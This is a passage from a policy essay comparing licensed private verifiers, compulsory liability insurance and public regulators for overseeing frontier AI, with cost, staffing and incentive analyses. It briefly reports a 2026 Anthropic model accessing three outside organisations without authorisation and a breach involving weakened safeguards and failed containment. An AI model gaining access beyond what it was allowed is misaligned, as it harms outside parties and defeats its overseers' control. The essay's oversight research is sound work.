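To get a licence, a verifier must send the state a plan for checking AI systems, and the state decides whether the plan is good enough. Under the California draft, applicants would also have to audit their own independence from industry, including their board and funding. This requirement is odd because it relies on the applicant's judgement when the state is still deciding whether to trust it. The licence would last three years.

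The developer then compares the licensed verifiers, chooses one and pays it. LawAI's main objection to the model is that this choice gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient with developers.

Next, the verifier designs and runs the tests. It might write a few hundred conversations in the voice of a distressed teenager and count how often the chatbot encourages self-harm. Some of these conversations should be long. Speakers at Fathom's workshop said that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, but real failures can emerge after hundreds of exchanges. Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a day of role-play in which Fathom and the AI research group Transluce rehearsed the process on two cases, one about self-harm and the other about security flaws in AI-written code.

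If the chatbot passes, the developer gets its certificate and can show it to customers and insurers straight away. The legal benefit comes later, if a family sues over a teenager's death. Under a rule like Ohio's, the court would start by presuming that the developer had taken reasonable care. The family would have to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case even without that rule, so the value of the presumption depends on how much evidence the court requires to overturn it.

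A verifier can also withdraw certification. The California draft required the verifier to decertify a model that didn't meet its requirements and to report to the attorney general and the legislature every year. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that loses its certificate can keep selling the chatbot, but without the legal protection. In Hadfield and Freedman's account, the government can revoke the verifier's licence if its plan turns out to be misleading, it loses its independence, or new technology makes its methods obsolete.

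### What continuous monitoring would add

A certificate is based on the model version the verifier tested. Ball notes that developers update their models almost every week, so about fifty updates could go out between yearly audits. A monitoring vendor could check each new version as people start using it.

Continuous monitoring can also find rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in a million, an auditor who reads 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing an example. A vendor that scanned 100 million conversations a month could find about 100. But if its software also flagged one in every thousand harmless conversations, those 100 would be mixed with about 100,000 false alarms. The AI Office's small evaluation unit couldn't sort through that many, so the vendor would have to investigate its own alerts before reporting anything.

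Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to do some of this themselves. A bank regulator, for example, could require its clients to allow regular automated sampling of their transactions and of their AI systems' performance. A regulator of self-driving cars could analyse the cars' data for risky behaviour before it led to crashes, and might even have the power to change the cars' software.

Companies such as Arize AI and Fiddler AI already sell software that tracks how AI models behave in use. Their customers are mainly businesses that build or use AI applications, and these businesses receive the alerts. Other companies, such as Schellman, sell assessments, which are closer to audits. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Schellman's chief executive asks who audits the AI auditors. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026)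 that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the developers or by vendors they select.

A vendor's findings won't reliably reach a regulator unless the law or the contract requires it. A law could oblige vendors to report certain serious findings within a few days and forbid clients to dismiss vendors for reporting. It would also have to give vendors data directly from the developer's systems, since a developer that chose the data could leave out the worst cases. The law would also have to specify which private conversations vendors may pass to the government, because some users would reasonably see this as surveillance.

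A less direct route would be for the verifier to hire the vendor. Virginia General Assembly (2026), a bill on licensing IVOs, defines a "security vendor" as an outside company that a developer or an IVO hires to evaluate an AI system. If the IVO were the client, it would see the findings first and could withdraw the certificate in response. The vendor would not have to worry about offending the developer directly, but it would still depend on an IVO that the developer pays.

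### Can a government judge the verifiers?

A government that can't judge AI systems may not be able to judge the companies that check them either. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need more technical experts of their own. They cite two cases where governments relied on others to do the checking and supervised them too little: credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and US aviation officials' oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

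Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that results are easier to judge than methods. A transport ministry that doesn't understand a self-driving car's software can still count crashes and see which private regulator's clients have too many. Competing regulators would also have a reason to expose each other's cheating. And the government might have to watch only five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

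Much of this doesn't apply to frontier AI. There are so few frontier developers that a government that licensed five or ten verifiers would have about as many organisations to watch as if it regulated the developers directly. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market.

Catastrophes are also too rare to be a good measure of a verifier's performance. If a good verifier has five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, it has about a 61% chance of getting through ten years without one. A lax verifier whose five clients each have a 2% chance still has about a 36% chance of doing the same. A clean record over a decade would therefore be weak evidence that a verifier was doing its job, and the government couldn't responsibly wait for a catastrophe to reveal that it wasn't.

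So for the worst risks the government has to judge methods, which is why the bioweapons example needs a panel of experts. This weakens the argument from the technical deficit but doesn't defeat it, because reviewing a good test is usually easier than inventing one, and a small panel might be able to supervise verifiers that employ many more specialists. The panel would still have to repeat some tests itself, or it would know only what the verifiers told it.

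The policy researcher Anton Leicht worries in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that governments would let even this expertise decline. Officials who leave the details to private bodies have less reason to stay in touch with experts and industry, which leaves them less able to take over in an emergency. Leicht would accept private governance only if the government also seriously expanded its own capacity. Hadfield and Clark also want well-funded government oversight, so they disagree with Leicht mainly about whether politicians would keep paying for it once private verifiers seemed to have things under control.

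### What a safe harbor rewards

A safe harbor is worth only as much to a developer as the lawsuit losses it can expect to avoid. If certification costs $20 million a year and the developer sees a 2% yearly chance of losing a $500 million misuse case, its expected loss is $10 million a year and it has no financial reason to join. If courts were so unpredictable that the same case might cost $5 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million and the developer would have a strong reason to join. Leicht concludes that the scheme works best when developers fear liability law, so making the law clearer and more reasonable would weaken their incentive to join.

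A developer that has joined is rewarded only for what the certificate requires. Suppose $5 million of fraud detection would prevent $40 million of harm to fraud victims, but the verifier's standard doesn't mention fraud. A developer that expected to pay for that harm would install the detection. A developer with a full safe harbor would save nothing in damages by installing it, and leaving it out might not count as gross negligence. The victims could still sue the fraudsters if they could find them, but would recover money only if the fraudsters had any.

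Ball would reply that liability does this job badly anyway. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half of the money from tort cases reaches the victims. Ball also expects corporate customers to care about a developer's reputation, which might lead them to reward safety work beyond the standard. They seem more likely to reward work that prevents harm to themselves than work that prevents fraud against strangers.

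A rebuttable presumption would keep more of the incentive, because fraud victims could still try to show that the developer had ignored an obvious precaution. Ball accepts this as an alternative but expects some developers would stay out. In any voluntary scheme, stronger protection attracts more developers but gives them less reason to do more than the standard requires.

Ball would also let legislators limit the safe harbor to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would then remain liable for the largest harms, which they may be unable to pay for. Leicht adds that some developers believe their models will transform the world, and that the prospect of a long lawsuit won't deter them. Neither the safe harbor nor the threat of losing it would matter much to such developers.

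Leicht concludes that only the state can step in before the harm occurs. Hadfield and Freedman's partial answer is that governments could make verification a condition of selling in their markets. The certificate would then be much like a permit, and governments would have to be willing to keep a popular model off the market when a verifier refused to certify it.

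## The case for insurers

An insurer that has to pay for the harm a model causes has a financial reason to refuse to cover a dangerous developer. In July 2026 Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow at LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), proposed requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then do the checking that Fathom wants IVOs to do.

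### A verifier that loses money when it is wrong

An auditor that overlooks a developer's poor security still keeps its fee. Suppose an insurer charges the developer $10 million a year to cover up to $500 million of harm that the developer causes. If the yearly chance of a full claim is 1%, the insurer expects to pay out $5 million a year and makes a profit. If poor security raises the chance to 4%, it expects to pay out $20 million and loses an average of $10 million a year. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to find out about the developer's security before it signs.

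Weil thinks this would change the effect of competition. Developers can give their business to the most lenient IVO. They would like a lenient insurer too, but an insurer loses the client if it charges too much and has to pay the claims if it charges too little.

The government would have less to judge than under the IVO model. It would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and behaved properly, neither of which requires assessing any AI model. Insurers could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an outside testing firm, whose client would then want an accurate answer. Developers would get no safe harbor. Weil suggests that Congress could add the insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers.

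Having its own money at risk gives an insurer a good incentive to prevent a loss only if it could pay for that loss. Weil concedes that for much larger losses, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposal would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. But many precautions reduce the risk of both insurable and much larger losses, including better protection against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents. For example, the Hugging Face breach involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, which could also lead to a much worse incident.

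The overlap helps only if insurers' claims come from failures of that kind. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An insurer whose biggest claims came from copyright suits would mostly ask clients about their training data, because better containment would not have reduced those claims.

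### How an insurer controls a company's conduct

By some estimates, liability insurers make 90% of payments to people who win injury claims, so they already have a large stake in how carefully companies behave. Cristian Trout describes how insurers can use that stake in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 paper on frontier AI.

Insurers can start by tying the price of coverage to safety. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff who inspect the plants, and it adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find. Some car insurers offer possible discounts to drivers who agree to be monitored. In a recent US study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, which Trout cites, the drivers who agreed tended to be safer to begin with, and they became 30% safer once the monitoring started.

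A deductible makes the company pay the first part of each loss, for example the first $50 million of a $500 million claim. This gives it some reason to stay careful. (The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that a deductible shouldn't count as something insurance achieves, since it is simply the part of the loss that the company hasn't insured.)

Insurers can also insist on precautions. Cyber insurers have required multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. If an insured company breaks the terms of its policy, the insurer may refuse to pay.

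Weil proposes annual policies that cover a developer's whole operation, so that coverage can keep up with frequent model updates. The insurer would monitor ordinary updates under the existing policy and reassess the risk after a new frontier training run, a public release of a model's weights, or signs of abilities beyond those it had evaluated. It would charge more where there was little evidence, so developers could lower their premiums by being easier to examine.

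The most powerful of these tools is refusing cover, because under a mandate a developer that nobody would insure could not legally operate.

### When insurance increases the harm

Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm that would probably gain from a larger market but did not fund the paper. The paper still takes seriously the possibility that insurance increases harm overall because moral hazard outweighs insurers' efforts to prevent losses.

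Suppose a developer has a 5% yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $3 million yearly precaution would cut that chance to 1%. Without insurance, the precaution saves the developer $4 million a year in expected damages, so it is worth buying. If the developer insures everything above the first $10 million, its own saving falls to $400,000 and it skips the precaution. An insurer that could verify the precaution would save $3.6 million a year in expected claims. If it passed this saving on as a lower premium, the precaution would be worth buying again.

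Even this perfectly informed insurer only restores the incentives the developer had without insurance. To do better, it needs to correct a mistake or bad incentive that existed before the insurance. Suppose the founders wrongly believe that the chance of harm is 1% and that the precaution would cut it to 0.2%. Without insurance, they expect the precaution to save only $800,000, so they don't buy it. An insurer that correctly puts the chance at 5% would take $3.6 million off their premium if they bought it. Trout calls this kind of improvement a "net regulatory effect".

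The paper finds several such problems in frontier AI. Founders tend to be optimists, and the company that builds the most powerful systems fastest may well be the one that most underestimates the danger. Developers are also racing for market share. Each has too little reason to pay for safety research that its competitors can use, or to worry about how a disaster it caused would damage the whole industry's reputation.

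These problems are worst for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. If a chatbot often gives its users bad advice, they complain or leave, and the developer learns from it. Trout sees much less for insurers to improve in such cases.

Weil is more concerned that developers may be unable to pay court judgments, and argues that compulsory cover would put insurers' capital behind those judgments. This argument is weak when applied to the largest developers. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, even by combining several policies, and concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay that much themselves. Trout's paper placed Anthropic among start-ups with few physical assets, but that is out of date. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing,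 so the money might be gone by the time victims won a case.

For companies of this size, the case for insurance depends mainly on whether insurers would judge the danger better than developers do and make developers act on it sooner.

### The mandate Trout recommends

Insurers give more attention to a few large policies than to many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more than their share. When losses are small, an insurer can sell limited cover and learn from the claims. If one claim might cost billions, it can't afford to learn that way, so it has to study the risk in advance.

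Specialised insurers also do better, especially mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. Nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals. Members pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to watch the others, and they get back the money that prevention saves.

An insurer's incentive to prevent harm also depends on the liability rule. If a developer is liable only when it was careless, its insurer can save money by helping it look careful or hide evidence. Courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does, so an insurer that covered every developer might prefer industry standards to stay low. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, which leaves less to argue about in court and makes preventing harm a better investment for the insurer.

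Trout uses these conditions to compare two possible mandates.

| Feature | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate (recommended) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, many of them small | Specific catastrophic harms |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | About $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | Insurers can't exclude the named catastrophes |
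| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers; no subsidiary that insures only its parent |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for small policies and wait for claims data, while the largest companies insured themselves through subsidiaries. Under the narrow mandate, ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell the required amount of cover. Trout expects them to stop well short of $2 billion, probably at around $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover through a pool if they didn't. The US nuclear industry has one mutual and one pool.

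Insurers suggested yearly premiums of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for smaller AI catastrophe policies, far above the 0.05% to 0.5% typical of cyber policies. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, but Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. A 20% discount for better safety would save $40 million a year, and a company of that size could plausibly earn more than that by releasing a new model a week earlier. Price alone would therefore do little to change its behaviour, so the insurer would have to rely on the policy's conditions and the threat to refuse cover.

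A mutual might be reluctant to use that threat, since its owners would be the handful of developers it was supposed to control. They could lend it engineers with expertise that ordinary insurers lack, and they would share the bill for a disaster. But they would also all want lenient conditions. And if members could vote to deny a rival cover, they could shut it down. The required financial rating should help the insurer resist pressure to charge too little, but it wouldn't settle who decides that a member is too dangerous to insure.

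### Boilers, electricity, cars and fuel tanks

Supporters of insurance can point to some well-known successes. Weil notes that insurers built the inspection systems behind boiler safety and long made aviation cover depend on airworthiness and pilots' qualifications.

Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private certifier whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil thinks UL's history favours insurers. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electricity because they paid when buildings burned. Today manufacturers pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks this still works because buyers are usually the people a product could hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. That may not hold for AI, because a company hacked by someone else's AI agent may never have been the developer's customer.

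This reading is plausible, but a history of who founded and paid for UL can't show how many fires the insurers prevented. The boiler example has the same limitation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rates cars on safety, including how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Car insurers fund it because they pay for crashes, and they were developing crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency. A few large insurers could organise this much more easily than millions of drivers could. The comparison with AI is imperfect. Insurers fund the institute, rather than the carmakers whose products it rates, whereas a frontier developer would choose its insurer and pay the premium. Crashes are also common enough for insurers to find out fairly quickly whether the ratings are any good.

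Car insurance can also make some drivers less careful. In a 2004 study of traffic deaths that Trout cites, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence of this moral hazard from people taking up insurance. The ratings that insurance pays for may still save lives.

Pollution is a more direct test of the claim that insurance works best for large accidents. Trout cites research on oil spills and leaking storage tanks, including a 2011 study of underground tanks by Haitao Yin, Alex Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther, as evidence that insurance reduced harm overall. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling also found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes where companies might otherwise escape their debts through bankruptcy. The results are worse for small, frequent pollution. A 2022 study by Shiyi Chen and colleagues found moral hazard among insured firms, and other research finds a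 weak benefit at best.

This pattern fits the case for a narrow mandate, although Trout describes only the direction of these effects, not their size. Fuel tanks are also easier to insure than AI models. An inspector can check a tank's age and whether it leaks, while nobody has an equally simple test of whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

### What went wrong with cyber insurance

Abraham and Schwarcz collected less flattering cases in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Some insurers failed to counter moral hazard, and some cut prices to win customers. Others encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. Competition can also discourage insurers from paying for prevention. If an insurer spends $10 million helping a developer fix its security, a rival that spent nothing can offer the now safer developer a lower premium the next year. Abraham and Schwarcz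 accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective, which is one reason Trout wants a single insurer for the whole industry.

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the criticism to AI in a 2025 paper on the lessons of cybersecurity. Cyber insurers struggled to tell which clients were well protected, so they based premiums mainly on easily verified facts, such as a company's size and sector. If AI insurers did the same, a careful developer would pay about as much as a careless one with similar revenue. Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers hired lawyers who buried damning information after an attack, which reduced what the client owed but increased the risk of further harm. This practice would be especially damaging in AI, because regulators and other developers would need that information.

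Trout replies that cyber insurers have at least priced the risk well overall. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion and WannaCry about $60 million. Yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, below the 40% to 60% that insurers typically aim for. Their losses jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this mostly to the pandemic, when attackers exploited hurried moves to remote work, and notes that losses later fell back to earlier levels.

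These figures are reassuring about insurers' finances but are weak evidence about safety. An insurer can make money without preventing any attacks if it charges every client enough or excludes the worst attacks from coverage. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and limits on catastrophic losses contributed to the profits, and that good pricing overall doesn't show that insurers can distinguish one client's risk from another's.

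Crude premiums might still be of some use. If they rise with the scale of a developer's operations, they make it more expensive to deploy AI quickly and widely, even if they don't reward care. Insurers can also require a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk, as they did with multi-factor authentication, though they have to know that it works.

Insurers also have to know which dangers to look for. Life insurers coped fairly well with the pandemic because they had planned for epidemics, but business-interruption insurers took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers are good at pricing dangers they have already identified and bad at pricing others, and suggests that an AI mandate could require them to search systematically for new threats. Frontier AI will probably produce threats that nobody has listed, although a government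 agency would also have trouble foreseeing them.

### What insurers cover in late 2026

Developers can already hold several policies that might pay for harm from AI. Errors-and-omissions insurance may pay if an AI agent gives wrong information or writes faulty code. General liability insurance may pay if a product containing AI injures someone, and some cyber policies may pay if an agent creates a security hole. At the end of 2025 very few of these policies mentioned AI, but brokers expected them to cover most kinds of loss seen so far, according to Trout. Courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, so insurers had a good reason to make the wording clearer.

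Many insurers are excluding AI from their coverage. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported that insurers appeared to be preparing such exclusions in August 2026. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies. An insurer that has excluded AI losses has no financial reason to inspect a client's models.

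Some insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Weil reports that underwriters at Lloyd's of London now back policies for losses from chatbot errors. Some cyber insurers also cover deepfake fraud and security failures caused by AI. These losses are small compared with the catastrophes that frontier rules address.

In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that most companies haven't bought a policy written specifically for AI, and that standard cybersecurity measures did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, so the 92% figure deserves some caution. If it is even roughly right, insurers can't simply reuse the conditions they impose on cyber clients.

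Insurers have not agreed on new standards for AI. According to Weil, some AI companies have joined efforts to write safety standards linked to insurance. But Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that in September the market was split over what to cover and had no clear standard. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* calls insurance "not a ready-made lever" for getting companies to accept outside checks, because AI insurance needs many of the same things that AI auditing still lacks. This is a problem for Weil, who expects insurers to draw on a growing supply of independent evaluators.

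Bringing insurers back would not necessarily make frontier AI safer. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants a stronger insurance market so that businesses adopt AI faster. A business that uses a chatbot mostly needs cover for ordinary mistakes, and a market for that cover could grow quickly without anyone studying catastrophic risks.

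The clearest recent evidence on whether a frontier developer has insurance for large harms to outsiders comes from Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company told investors that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

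Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic is badly insured. But it fits Trout's account of the market, in which existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit the payout for any one claim. Sellers adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit.

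A mandate would therefore require developers to buy cover that may not exist. Weil thinks the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium. Trout thinks that halting AI development because nobody sells the insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory". A developer charged a high premium by an insurer that has examined its safety learns what its risks cost and perhaps how to reduce them. But if every insurer refuses cover because none understands the technology, a careful developer has to stop along with a reckless one.

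## The case for a public regulator

A public agency could examine a model that no insurer understands well enough to cover, and it could stop a reckless developer while letting careful ones continue. It can have legal powers that auditors and insurers lack, and it doesn't depend on the companies it checks to rehire it.

### What a government can do that others can't

An auditor or insurer sees only what a developer agrees to show it. Suppose nine of ten developers invite testers in and the tenth, which has the weakest security, refuses. The tests then miss the developer that most needs them. An agency that can demand evidence could examine that developer first.

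The EU's AI Office used this power after two incidents in summer 2026: OpenAI's Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered some documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. A private auditor in the same position could have asked again or resigned.

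Governments also control secrets that some tests depend on. A tester checking whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon has to recognise a correct answer, and much of the knowledge needed to do so is classified. A government can clear private contractors to see it, so officials don't have to run every test themselves, but the government must decide who runs them.

The power to stop a release is harder to delegate. A verifier can refuse a certificate and an insurer can refuse cover, but a developer can release the model anyway unless the law requires one or the other, and a public body has to enforce that law. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously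 raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

A public agency's income need not depend on its findings. Even if companies fund it, they can do so through a levy set by law. If ten developers each owe $20 million a year, the agency collects $200 million whether it passes or fails their models. A developer that dislikes its result can't pay a different agency instead, as it could with a private auditor.

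Finally, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Delaying a model for three months might avert a small risk of disaster but also delay useful medical research. Technical tests can inform that choice but can't settle it, and the people who bear the risk have a reasonable claim to a say. They can vote out a government that chooses badly, but have no similar power over an auditor's partners or an insurer's shareholders.

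### Nine auditing regimes

In 2024, Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes to work out how much AI auditing a government should do itself. Eight were American and covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms.

The researchers scored each industry low, medium or high on seven factors, using rough proxies for those that are hard to measure. For example, they used typical salaries to estimate how rare the auditors' skills were, and the number of Google News results to estimate how much the public cared. Four of the factors made up what they called criticality: how uncertain the risk is, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is.

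Public bodies did more of the oversight in highly critical industries dominated by a few companies. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 across the factors and aviation averaged 2.43. Accounting and radio devices, where private auditors did most of the oversight, averaged 1.43.

AI could fall anywhere from 1.7, just above credit ratings, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. A government therefore has to judge how dangerous AI is before it can use the comparison to decide how to treat AI. The break-ins of 2026 make the lower end harder to defend than it was when the study came out.

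The study turns the pattern into three steps:

1. Ask whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor that the public body appoints should do it. Auditors chosen by the company are suitable only where people understand the risk well and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. A large number of routine audits favours private firms, provided they don't need sensitive information.
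3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

Stein and colleagues think the role of public bodies in AI testing should depend on how deep a test goes. A black-box test uses a model as a customer would, a white-box test examines its internal workings, and a grey-box test falls somewhere between. They want public bodies directly involved in white-box and grey-box tests for the gravest risks, such as weapons. Private firms under public supervision would run standard benchmark tests and most audits of a company's management and security.

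The split between public and private auditing could change over time. In aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidance, and could then hand some of the auditing to private firms. A government that starts with private auditors might learn much less, because an auditor has little reason to share anything valuable it learns. This is a good reason for a government to do some difficult tests itself, even where a private firm could do them more cheaply.

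The study acknowledges that it didn't measure how well the audits work, but assumed that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the industry's conditions. With only nine cases, it also can't show whether governments took charge of aviation and nuclear security for good reasons, because of an old scandal, or because the experts already worked for them.

### How many people the job would take

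Stein and colleagues estimated a regulator's size by counting the public staff who do audit work in other American industries and scaling the numbers to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue, roughly what the US industry earned in 2024.

| Regime | Actual public audit staff | Scaled to a $25bn industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 |
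| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings, radio devices, accounting | 30 or fewer each | under 30 |

The estimate that a regulator in the US or the EU would need hundreds of staff assumes that AI remains critical and concentrated. Most of the staff would have to be technical specialists, as are more than 70% of the audit team members at the US Food and Drug Administration. An agency that only supervised private auditors could use more generalists.

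Estimating the number of auditors from revenue has become less reliable. Aviation has about 29 public auditors for each billion dollars of annual revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, so by the same ratio it would need almost 2,000 auditors of its own, even though it doesn't have many times more models to test than it did in 2024. The study warns that revenue may be a poor guide to the demand for audits.

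Its appendix contains a more useful estimate, based on the work itself. If the risks prove critical, expert attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of one model might occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. Deeper tests of the model's abilities and tendencies might occupy another 10 to 100 for a month. An agency that ran both on ten major models a year would need between 17 and 167 full-time staff. Checking a developer's risk-management paperwork takes only one or two people a few weeks.

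### What public bodies have in late 2026

Public bodies did little auditing of advanced AI when Stein and colleagues wrote their paper. Since then, the UK has built a large technical team and the EU has gained legal powers. The US has a small testing centre with no legal powers.

| | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | No permanent director in November 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140, about 40 of them on AI safety |
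| Annual funding | About $10m | About $80m | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand it |
| Power over releases | None | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until September 2026, when President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page explains. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The mandate also includes an unusual duty for a safety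 inspector, which is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* shows a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people, $28 million for 112 and $100 million for 400, before any spending on computing.

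The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is closer to what the testing work requires. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, within the range of 17 to 167. But it is a research organisation inside a government department, and it tests companies' models with their cooperation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. Because AISI relies on companies' cooperation, it has some reason to avoid upsetting them, even if they don't pay it.

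The safety unit of the EU's AI Office has more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. An expansion should bring the whole Office to about 165 people, according to the news site Forkast, but many of them work on other parts of the AI Act. The Office has the strongest powers of the three bodies but a much smaller technical team than the UK's.

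### Powers on paper and people to use them

Research on securities law helps show whether a regulator's powers or its staff matter more. These laws require companies to give investors accurate information when they sell shares. For *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer asked lawyers in 49 countries which rules would apply to a new share offering. They used the answers to score how much a company had to disclose, how easily misled investors could sue, and how strong public enforcement was. The public enforcement score included the supervisor's powers to make rules, investigate and issue orders, and the criminal penalties for breaches.

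La Porta and colleagues found that countries with stronger disclosure rules and easier lawsuits tended to have more developed stock markets. They found little evidence that public enforcement helped, which seems to favour private enforcers.

Jackson and Roe (2009) reached a different conclusion in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* because they measured public enforcement by a supervisor's budget relative to the economy and its staff relative to the population, rather than by its legal powers. Countries that spent more on enforcement had deeper financial markets. By this measure, public enforcement mattered about as much as disclosure and more than investors' ability to sue.

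Suppose two countries adopt identical securities laws, but one employs 400 people to enforce them and the other employs 20. The 2006 study would give both the same score for public enforcement. If the first country then developed a much larger stock market, the study would count this as evidence that public enforcement made no difference, while Jackson and Roe would count it as evidence that it did.

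Their measure is better for judging what an agency actually does, but a large stock market creates more work for a supervisor and more money to pay for it, so the size of the market may explain the budget rather than the reverse. Neither study was an experiment, and both used the size and health of financial markets to judge enforcement, which is quite different from judging whether it prevents a catastrophe. The results on lawsuits also carry over poorly to AI safety tests, because a skipped test, unlike a false prospectus, may leave nobody with a loss to sue over.

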